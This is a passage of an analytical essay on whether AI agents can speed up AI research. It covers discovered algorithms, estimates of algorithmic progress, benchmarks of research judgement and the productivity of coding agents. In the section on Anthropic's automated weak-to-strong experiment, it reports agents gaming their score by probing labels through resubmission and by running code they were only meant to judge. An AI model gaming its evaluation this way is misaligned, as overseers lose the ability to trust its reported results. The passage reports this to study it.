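Others had come close. In 2022 AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, found a method that needs only 47 multiplications but works only in binary arithmetic. A 1967 method by Shmuel Winograd takes 48, but it relies on ab being equal to ba. That holds for numbers but not for matrices, so the method can't be applied to blocks of a larger matrix, which is how such methods speed up large multiplications. The closest precedent is a similar result announced by Igor Kaporin, as Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) note in *A non-commutative algorithm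 for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. Kaporin's paper appeared in November 2024, six months before Google's announcement, and used a more conventional numerical search.

People soon improved AlphaEvolve's method. In June 2025 Dumas and colleagues converted it into an equivalent one that doesn't need complex numbers. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents a later version that reduces rounding errors.

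The practical value is small so far. The saving is one multiplication in 49, and the method needs many extra additions. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces the total for large n × n matrices to about 7.375 × n^2.792 operations. Winograd's later refinement of Strassen's method takes about 6 × n^2.807. The new method therefore needs fewer operations only when

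n^0.0149 > 7.375/6,

which means matrices with more than about a million rows. AlphaEvolve's speedup of a Gemini kernel did not come from this method.

AlphaEvolve has also produced a learning algorithm. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how Google DeepMind used it to find algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. Programs for these games often learn by tracking regret, a measure of how much better each action would have done than the program's actual play, and they give old regrets less weight. AlphaEvolve found a version, called VAD-CFR, that adjusts this weighting according to how unstable the learning is. VAD-CFR beat leading methods, but it is a variant of an approach that people had been refining since 2007.

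### An agent inside the training run

In most of these searches, a network's design stays fixed while it trains. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes a coding agent that changes the network during training. The agent examines the network's internal activity, looks for something the network is failing to learn, and can change the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture. It also writes small programs and inserts them into the network as "code layers". Ordinary training then determines how much the network relies on them.

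The company, the only source for these results, says the agent also invented one of its main diagnostic tools, a "phantom gradient" meant to measure what the network needs to do but cannot yet do. One of the agent's code layers lets a language model correct itself using its recent errors. In another experiment, adding layers during training gave different results from including them at the start.

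The largest gain came on CLRS-Text, a collection of problems based on classical algorithms such as sorting. A Transformer learned to solve problems of the sizes in its training data but often failed on sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Code layers raised its accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. This task suits the method unusually well because a short program can solve many such problems exactly, whereas nobody knows a program like that for most uses of language models.

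The company also had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash work on itself as the agent. With a code layer that reads the model's internal activity, its score on two 2026 mathematics contests rose from 64% to 71%, or roughly four more correct answers out of about 60. This experiment is more relevant to commercial AI than the one on algorithms, but a much broader test would be needed to show a general improvement.

Networks that grow during training date back to at least 1990, when the cascade-correlation method added units to a network as it learned. The newer element in doubleAI's approach is an agent that diagnoses a problem and writes a specific program to fix it. Of these cases, this approach is the closest to a possible new paradigm, because it would change the basic method of learning if it became the usual way to train models. But people had the idea of putting an agent inside the training run, and the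 agent invented particular tools and layers.

### What level each discovery reaches

| Discovery | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lion | Better recipe | New update rule, same network and goal |
| ASI-Arch's best designs | Possibly a better recipe | Small gains, slower training |
| Context-First DeltaNet | Better recipe | Modest gains at equal compute |
| DiscoRL | Better recipe | Learned rule within ordinary reinforcement learning |
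| 48-multiplication method | Performance engineering | Same mathematical output |
| doubleAI's code layers | Better recipe, if confirmed | Gains on a few tasks |

The level doesn't depend on how original the discovery is. The 48-multiplication method may be harder to find than Context-First DeltaNet, but a network that used the 48-multiplication method would learn the same thing as one that didn't.

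DiscoRL is the hardest to classify. If future models depended on learned update rules, historians would reasonably call that a new paradigm. But they would probably credit the people who developed meta-learning, because those people had the idea of searching for update rules and the machine found a particular one. None of the six is yet the basis for most later improvements, as the Transformer is.

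### Could the laboratories be hiding stronger cases?

Companies keep some useful discoveries made by AI to themselves. When Google announced AlphaEvolve, it had already been using a rule the system had found for scheduling data-centre jobs for more than a year. A better training method would be more valuable to competitors than a scheduling rule, so a company has more reason to keep it secret. Since Claude leads a substantial share of Anthropic's research, Anthropic very likely has unpublished improvements to its training methods.

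It is less likely that a company is hiding a new paradigm, though it is possible. Large ideas have been hard to keep secret for long. OpenAI revealed its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining the training in detail, and DeepSeek published a working method four months later. Companies also like to announce what their AI has achieved, as OpenAI did with its mathematical proofs, and they could claim credit for an invention without revealing how it works.

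Both arguments apply best to discoveries that are at least a year old. Coding agents became reliable only around December 2025, and the models that produced the autumn's mathematical results are even newer. An important idea from one of these systems could easily still be in testing, and its developers might not yet recognise its importance.

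## How much of past progress came from a few large ideas

Past progress gives some idea of how far agents could advance AI through small improvements alone, without finding a new paradigm. If most past progress came from hundreds of small gains, such agents could match or exceed the past pace. If most of it came from two or three ideas, they would have to be far more productive than people just to match that pace.

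The best evidence concerns pretraining.

### How small gains combine

Researchers estimate past compute multipliers in two ways. One is an ablation experiment, in which they replace one component of a modern model with its older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs. This can isolate the effect of a single change, but usually only in small models. The other is a statistical estimate, in which they collect published results and fit an equation that relates each model's loss to its size, data and release date. This method can cover large models, but it is hard to separate the effects of different ideas this way.

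Independent gains multiply, so ten improvements of 1.2 times each give a total gain of about 6.2 times (1.2¹⁰), as much as one large idea. Gains of 1.2 times are realistic. In a 2025 passage quoted in Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote that AI companies frequently find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and once in a while about 10.

Because gains multiply, researchers use logarithms to calculate each idea's share of the total. An idea with multiplier m accounts for log m / log M of a total gain M, so an idea that produces a tenfold gain accounts for half of a hundredfold gain.

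A company can easily count a gain twice. Byrnes imagines one that uses 60% of its chips' arithmetic capacity. It buys more chips, and the share drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Engineers then rewrite the software and get back to 60%. The rewrite looks like a multiplier of 1.5, but the company counts that gain twice if it also counts all the new chips as growth in compute. Agents do a lot of this kind of work, so their reported multipliers may not add to a company's total as directly as they seem to.

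### The 2024 estimate: steady progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took the statistical approach with 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They assumed that better methods act like a steady increase in a model's size and data. A model with N parameters, released in year Y, counts as having

N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)),

where Y₀ is a reference year and a is the rate of progress. Data gets the same treatment with its own rate. The rates that best fitted the published results imply that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

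Between 2014 and 2023, that trend would make training 22,000 times as efficient. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer contributed a factor of 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7), or about 20% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The other 80% would then have come from a steady stream of other improvements, which would be a good sign for using agents that make only small gains.

Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000 figure. They never directly observed a gain that large, and they noted that some ideas might help only at certain scales.

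### The 2025 experiments: two large changes

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing gains by training a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, reverting one component at a time, and retuning the learning rate.

Most of the gains were small. Normalising a layer's inputs instead of its outputs gave a 1.87-fold gain, and using AdamW instead of plain gradient descent gave a 1.67-fold gain. Rotary encoding of token positions gave 1.44-fold, although *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) had estimated 1.7. A newer activation function gave 1.17-fold, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made less than a 5% difference.

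The components also gave a smaller gain together than the product of their separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, the difference was 1.33 times, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 3.55. For the whole move from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the difference was 7.9 times, while the prediction was 21.7. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate the modern engine's contribution. If ten gains of 1.2 times each lost the same share of their effect as in these two cases, measured on a logarithmic scale, together they would give between 1.5 and 3.4 times instead of 6.2.

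Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenization raised the total from 7.9 to about 76, still far below 22,000.

The explanation they propose is that some gains grow with compute. They trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a power law to each, after subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for a Transformer of roughly the original design. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs M times as much, where

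M ∝ C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.33.

Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage. Modern components raised the Transformer's scaling exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093, so all the later changes tested barely affected how well it scales.

The other change that grew with compute was a correction to a scaling rule. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2022 Google DeepMind researchers showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that the rule made models too large and gave them too little text. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all the gains to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for the largest training runs of 2023:

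| Change | Multiplier | Share of total (log scale) | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% | Yes |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% | Yes |
| Other changes they tested | 2.6× | 12% | No |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% | |

It would take 32 gains of 1.2x each to equal the first row, if they multiplied perfectly. The second row is a large idea but not a new paradigm, because it changed only the model size and the amount of training text. An agent that only adjusted the training recipe could in principle have found it.

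### How far to trust the new estimate

The total of 3,360 is much less certain than it looks. The models in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ operations. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses. The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs scale, since researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers but not LSTMs.

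The two large changes account for most of the gain in all these variations, so that finding is more robust than the estimate of the total. It also explains why the 2024 estimate was so different. In Byrnes's hypothetical example, Transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If engineers did nothing in those years but build larger Transformers, the 2024 method would still show a tenfold improvement in algorithms, because it counts gains from using an old idea at a larger scale as progress over time.

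Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, largely accepts the criticism. In the February 2026 Epoch AI article, Ho writes that almost all existing estimates were misleading because they missed this effect and the effect of better data. But Ho doesn't think the new paper settles the matter, and still guesses that software makes training about ten times as efficient each year when post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

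Mixture-of-experts could be a third large idea, which would make progress look even more concentrated. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant twofold gain, but Tian and colleagues predict a gain that grows with compute and exceeds sevenfold at 10²² operations.

Some evidence points the other way. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares language models from different developers and finds that some needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Improvements shared by all developers reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.5 over the period. Nearly all large language models were already Transformers, so the architecture can't explain a 61-fold difference between companies. The difference presumably comes from data, training recipes and engineering, along with some tailoring of models to the benchmarks. The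 study covers only models without reasoning training.

### What a cheap test can find

An idea whose benefit grows with compute can be almost invisible in a small experiment. Under Gundlach and colleagues' formula, Chinchilla's rule beats Kaplan's by less than 10% at 10¹⁸ operations, by about 20% at 10²⁰, and by 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²². If an H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed and costs $3 an hour, a run of 10¹⁸ operations takes about 40 minutes and costs $2, while a run of 10²² takes about 7,000 chip-hours and costs $20,000. An agent could make thousands of $2 runs and see little reason to change the rule. Byrnes suggests that people took two years to notice the mistake in Kaplan's rule because it hardly mattered until training runs became very large. Comparing several budgets could have revealed the trend sooner.

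The Transformer would have been easier to spot. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) puts the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 6 times at 10¹⁵ operations, which an H100 can do in seconds, and 28 times at 10¹⁷. Researchers who saw only one of these figures would not have expected the advantage to eventually reach the hundreds.

More compute makes ideas that depend on scale easier to recognise. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now obviously beat a well-tuned LSTM. Larger experiments can therefore make up for some lack of research judgement. Conversely, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress has depended on growing compute, and that shortages of power or capital may limit compute growth. Using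 figures from the earlier version of Gundlach's paper, Forethought calculates that algorithms improved 21,400-fold at the compute actually used, but would have improved only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations.

This dependence on compute may look stronger in the historical record than it really is. Compute was growing quickly, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that scale. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers and their AI agents might look for different ideas and find more of them.

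### When small-scale gains carry over

The opposite danger is that a trick works only in small models. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The NanoGPT speedrun contains some of these. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a 2026 follow-up to the experiments, Gundlach finds that speedrun improvements give slightly larger gains in small models. Some tricks, such as a particular learning-rate adjustment, may suit only one model size.

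Wen and colleagues found that Muon's lead over AdamW, too, shrank in larger models. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes this kind of decline to poorly adjusted settings, because an optimiser's best settings change with the width and depth of the network. When the researchers adjusted the learning rate and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) by the right rules, Muon and two related optimisers kept a lead of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the lead quickly disappeared.

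A gain that disappears in a larger model may therefore be real but need different settings. This matters for agents, which often test a new optimiser without retuning it. Muon carried over to very large models, and most of the speedrun's other gains look similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Small experiments can produce lasting improvements, but somebody has to work out how each one scales.

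### What the accounting leaves out

Giving each idea a share of the total also hides how much the ideas depend on one another. Many later gains would be small without the Transformer. For example, AdamW helps Transformers a great deal, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers. The Transformer also depended on later work, because its 352-fold advantage exists only at a scale that people could not have reached without better normalisation, more stable training and faster kernels. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) argue that work on models contributed mainly by removing obstacles to using more compute.

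The usual figures measure the amount of arithmetic, so they also miss most performance engineering. FlashAttention does slightly more arithmetic than ordinary attention, so by this measure it would look slightly worse. Training a model as good as GPT-2 now costs about 600 times less than in 2019. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, faster code for 2.5 and better data for 8. Gains from faster code are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time.

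Data may be the largest omission. Patel and Han took a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data was equivalent to 12 times as much compute, and the newer recipes to 3.7 times as much. Together they were equivalent to only about 15 times as much, less than the 44 times that multiplying the two gains would give, so these gains overlap as well.

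These figures give a rough speed for incremental work after the Transformer. Recipes alone improved 1.24-fold a year, and recipes and data together improved 1.57-fold. At those rates, people would take about 27 years to match a 352-fold idea with recipes alone, and about 13 years with recipes and data together. Agents limited to small gains would have to work much faster than that, which may be possible. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that automated researchers could find many of the data improvements by training on different datasets and comparing the results.

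The value of better data is uncertain at larger scales. Filtering out poor text helps small models, which have little capacity to waste on it, but Forethought cites a study in which filtering stopped helping once there was enough compute. Gundlach's follow-up attributes a gain of only 2 to 4 times to better text and gives more weight to how people use the text. For instance, GPT-2 probably made about ten passes over its training text, while its successors usually made one.

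None of these estimates properly covers post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises an analysis by Ho and Arden Berg, who found that on some benchmarks reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer. They estimated that the gain was equivalent to using about 10 times the pretraining compute, although reasoning models also cost more to run. Reasoning models are therefore another large idea, and probably another that depends on scale, because reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers if the model sometimes produces them. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, calls this advance partly a data breakthrough, because years of better training data had made models good enough for reinforcement learning to work.

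## Whether AI can choose what is worth trying

Small tests understated the value of both the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule, so a lab needs a way to decide which ideas deserve an expensive trial. That decision is part of research judgement, which also includes deciding which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. When a program can score the results, agents sometimes do better research than experienced people. Agents do worse when only an expert can judge the work, although there is less evidence for this and experts often disagree.

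### Research with an automatic score

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, an experiment in which agents ran a whole research project, from the first hypothesis to the final result. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and AI safety researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model teach a stronger one. In this project, the teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The student had to learn which of two chatbot answers people prefer, without seeing the correct labels.

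A program scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

PGR = (A − A_weak)/(A_strong − A_weak).

Here A is the student's accuracy with the method, A_weak is the teacher's accuracy, and A_strong is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. A score of 0 means the student is no more accurate than its teacher, and 1 means it is as accurate as it would be if trained on correct labels.

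Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The agents chose their own hypotheses and experiments, posted findings on a shared forum and could use one another's code. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The setup somewhat favoured the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and these two tuned old methods instead of looking for new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. But they succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail, and in those cases the agents' trials were a better guide than the researchers' judgement.

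The methods carried over unevenly to new settings. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming data that the agents had not used in the search. Another worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker there. Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production software. The method improved performance by half a point, which could be due to chance. They suspect that they measured the larger model's preferences badly, and they tried only this method, so the result is weak evidence about the one that scored 0.97.

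Agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. An agent could change one answer, resubmit the set and learn the correct label from whether the score rose. On the programming data, agents were supposed to predict whether pieces of code were correct, but they wrote tests and ran the code instead. People therefore still had to judge which results to trust.

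Anthropic extended the approach in August 2026. Agents trained small open models to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with success measured on public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in longer conversations run by an automated auditor. This is better evidence of transfer than the April experiment provided, though the larger model is still small by commercial standards.

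In both projects, people picked the problem and found a way to express success as a number before the agents started. Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect that once agents can propose and test ideas, the main bottleneck in such research will be designing a measure that the agents can improve without overfitting or cheating.

### Work that people have to grade

METR compared both kinds of work in its update of November 20, 2026. For tasks with checkable answers, it estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

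The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR has to estimate how long people need for each task, sometimes from only a few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied these estimates and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were unusually fast or slow.

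Models did less well on the tasks that required more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same article describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both assessments of evaluation design can be true if the bar is lower than what METR's staff would find useful, which would mean that models have made real progress from a low starting point.

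METR had noticed a similar contrast within a single model. In June 2026 it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but in September METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

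Results from ordinary work suggest the same. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks set by the company's employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Poor judgement is only one possible explanation, because real assignments also tend to have vaguer instructions and depend on context that the model may lack.

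Rating arguments is a cleaner test because the model is given everything it needs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a benchmark called LMCA from 1,461 arguments against positions in fields such as decision theory and AI safety. Experts dispute many of the positions, but they can still judge whether an argument is good. According to Epoch AI, a model's score depends on how closely its ratings match the experts'. METR included LMCA in its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. The skill matters for research judgement because a researcher who can't recognise a bad argument for an experiment is likely to waste time running it.

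### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether a model can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

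Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Each model's figure is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even Fable 5 may not be much better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models at general agent work, which suggests that this skill does not automatically improve along with other skills.

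Some of the errors followed a pattern. Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in response to a question, and in 18 of the 92 pairs both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 got 69% of the other 74 pairs right, so its overall 60% implies that it got about a quarter of these 18 right. Baig and colleagues found that models favoured the proposal that answered the question better, despite instructions not to concentrate on that. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but a consistent bias like this would probably be easier to correct than a complete lack of judgement.

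TASTE records which proposals researchers preferred, but nobody carried the proposals out. An older study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), shows why this matters. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford had 43 researchers each spend over 100 hours carrying out an idea from either a person or a language model. In an earlier study, reviewers who saw only the ideas had rated the models' ideas as more novel. When reviewers saw the results, the scores of the models' ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas, and the models lost their lead. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the study is poor evidence about today's agents' ideas, but it is still a good reason to distrust any test that judges ideas only on paper.

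### Choosing the next step

*When AI builds itself* includes a study of the smaller decisions that come up many times a day in research. Anthropic took 129 moments from Claude Code sessions in early 2026 in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was winning 64%.

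Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so the models faced weak opposition. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose that a model wins 64% of the time against poor moves and 20% against strong ones. If a fraction p of all the researcher's moves are poor, the model wins overall with probability

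0.64p + 0.20(1 − p).

This is above one half only if p is more than about 0.68, so the model would be a better guide than the researcher only if the researcher went wrong at more than two thirds of these moments.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. With 129 cases, each figure is uncertain by about eight points either way, so the improvement is probably real but its size is unclear. The judge may also have favored suggestions that resembled its own. Its verdicts on the strong human moves show that it didn't always side with the model, but it could still have had a milder bias. As with the TASTE proposals, nobody carried out the models' suggestions to see whether they would have worked.

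### Why judgement is hard to train

Reinforcement learning needs some attempts to turn out better than others. In a common version, a model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training uses the difference between each attempt's reward, r_i, and the average reward of the group, r̄:

A_i = r_i − r̄.

Attempts with a positive A become more likely, and those with a negative A become less likely. If every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of k contains at least one success is

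1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that speeds up a kernel one time in ten has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If only one research direction in a thousand works, trying 16 gives a 1.6% chance of finding one that does.

Each attempt would also take far longer than timing a kernel, since pursuing a research direction may take months and involve hundreds of decisions. A good result doesn't show which decisions contributed to it.

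A bad result is often just as hard to interpret, because the idea may be wrong or the test may be flawed. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe an idea that scores poorly only because the gradients became too large during training. An evolutionary search that uses only the score might abandon the whole direction. An agent that reads the training logs could find the fault, change a setting and run the test again, but it would need some judgement to do so.

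Training could use experts' opinions instead of final results. The difficulty is that experts are inconsistent. Before discussion, the researchers in the TASTE study agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. If two equally good judges each pick the better proposal with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

For this to equal 0.53, a has to be about 0.62, so a model trained on such ratings would learn from labels that are wrong almost four times in ten. Among judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, agreement rose to 68%, which corresponds to an a of 0.8. But only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion met that standard, and each took a lot of expert time. Rewarding a model for approval could also teach it to write attractive proposals instead of sound ones.

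Developers have therefore made faster progress where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found that improvement has sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and warns that the same may not be true of work that is harder to verify. Anthropic likewise says models are typically worse at tasks whose answers neither experiments nor mathematics can settle.

### Is judgement just another skill?

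Anthropic replies that research taste "might be just another AI capability", much as others have argued about invention. Models once had trouble explaining jokes and working out what other people know, and they got better at both. On this view, the next-step study and the improvement in evaluation design are early signs that models are getting better at research taste too.

Current models may already have some of this ability. Fable 5 scored 48% on TASTE at low reasoning effort and 60% with no limit on its reasoning. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* provides evidence that simple fine-tuning can bring out a model's ability to evaluate arguments. A judge trained this way could supply rewards for other models, which would partly make up for the missing signal. But in the April experiment, the agents quickly found weaknesses even in a scoring program based on correct answers, and a judge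 that relies on opinion would probably be easier to fool.

The claim that judgement is improving is therefore plausible, but rests on much weaker evidence than the trend in software does. The next-step study covers only Anthropic's models, and Anthropic calls the result an early signal. TASTE shows no steady rise from older to newer models, though it is too small to reveal a slow one. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

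### Trying more ideas instead

Better judgement may not be necessary if trials are easy enough to run. Wen, Qiu and colleagues ask whether a research team needs taste "or just diversity", since a team that tries enough different ideas will find the good ones anyway. Testing can also show that a plain idea works better than an elegant one.

Agents don't provide this diversity reliably. When all nine agents started without guidance, they soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own predictions. They made faster progress and reached a higher score when people gave each one a different, deliberately vague direction. Having Claude write many specific ideas in advance worked much worse, partly because the ideas were again too similar and partly because many that sounded principled failed.

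The value of judgement also depends on what a trial costs. If a fraction p of ideas work, a team needs 1/p trials on average to find one that does. If good judgement raises that fraction from 1% to 3%, the average number of trials falls from 100 to 33. With training runs that cost $2 each, this saves about $130, and a company could easily do without it. With runs that cost $20,000, it saves more than $1.3 million. Brute force is therefore a good substitute for judgement only in small experiments.

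Small experiments can't replace all the large ones, because some ideas fail until the model is good enough. In the April project, agents got little from reinforcement learning or from putting examples in the prompt, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues think both might work with more capable models. Reasoning models depended on better pretrained models in the same way. A lab that relies on small experiments could reject such an idea many times before its models are good enough for it to work.

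### Recognising a new paradigm

A perfect score on TASTE would mean that a model agrees with experienced researchers. Such a model would be useful for planning ordinary projects, but experienced researchers have often dismissed unfamiliar ideas, and the model would probably do the same. A model could also score badly on TASTE and still recognise an important idea that the raters would have missed. The next-step study is even less relevant to whether AI can choose what is worth trying, because it concerns the next move in projects that people had already chosen.

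*TastyBench* comes closer, because it tests whether models can predict which papers will gather citations fastest. The models did badly. But *TastyBench* also suggests that citations may be a flawed measure, and a paper on a fashionable subject can collect many without changing the field.

Researchers could run a better test by training a model only on text from before 2017 and having it choose which ideas of the time deserved a large experiment. A current model's training data already shows that attention turned out to matter, so its answer would prove nothing. Even with a suitable model, the test would have very few right answers, because the field has had only a handful of new paradigms.

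## From faster code to faster AI progress

Coding agents write most of Anthropic's code, and they have made kernels and small training programs much faster. For AI itself to improve faster as a result, the extra code has to help researchers get more done, their work has to produce better methods, and those methods have to produce more capable models. Part of the gain can disappear at each step.

### Eight times as much code

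By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. Before the company released Claude Code in February 2025, the share was a few per cent at most. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for four years, then began to climb when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it. It climbed faster once models could work alone for longer.

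Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". A model may take more lines than a person to do the same thing. When code is easier to produce, people also choose to write different things. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody would have spent four years on those errors, so it would be wrong to count the fixes as four years of saved work.

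Coding is also only part of research. Suppose that a researcher's total output depends equally on code and on everything else, such as planning and reading results:

output ∝ √(code × other work).

Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If half the lines are padding, output only doubles. A note from METR also starts from the eightfold figure and concludes that AI has plausibly more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done.

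### What people report and what trials measure

Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

The meaning of "four times as much" is unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, suggests a strict test based on labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the work people get done in a given time. Anthropic's uplift is 4 if the company would be equally happy with no AI but with every technical employee able to work four hours for each hour that passed, at everything from coding to meetings. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely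 that the uplift was that high. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and pointed out that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

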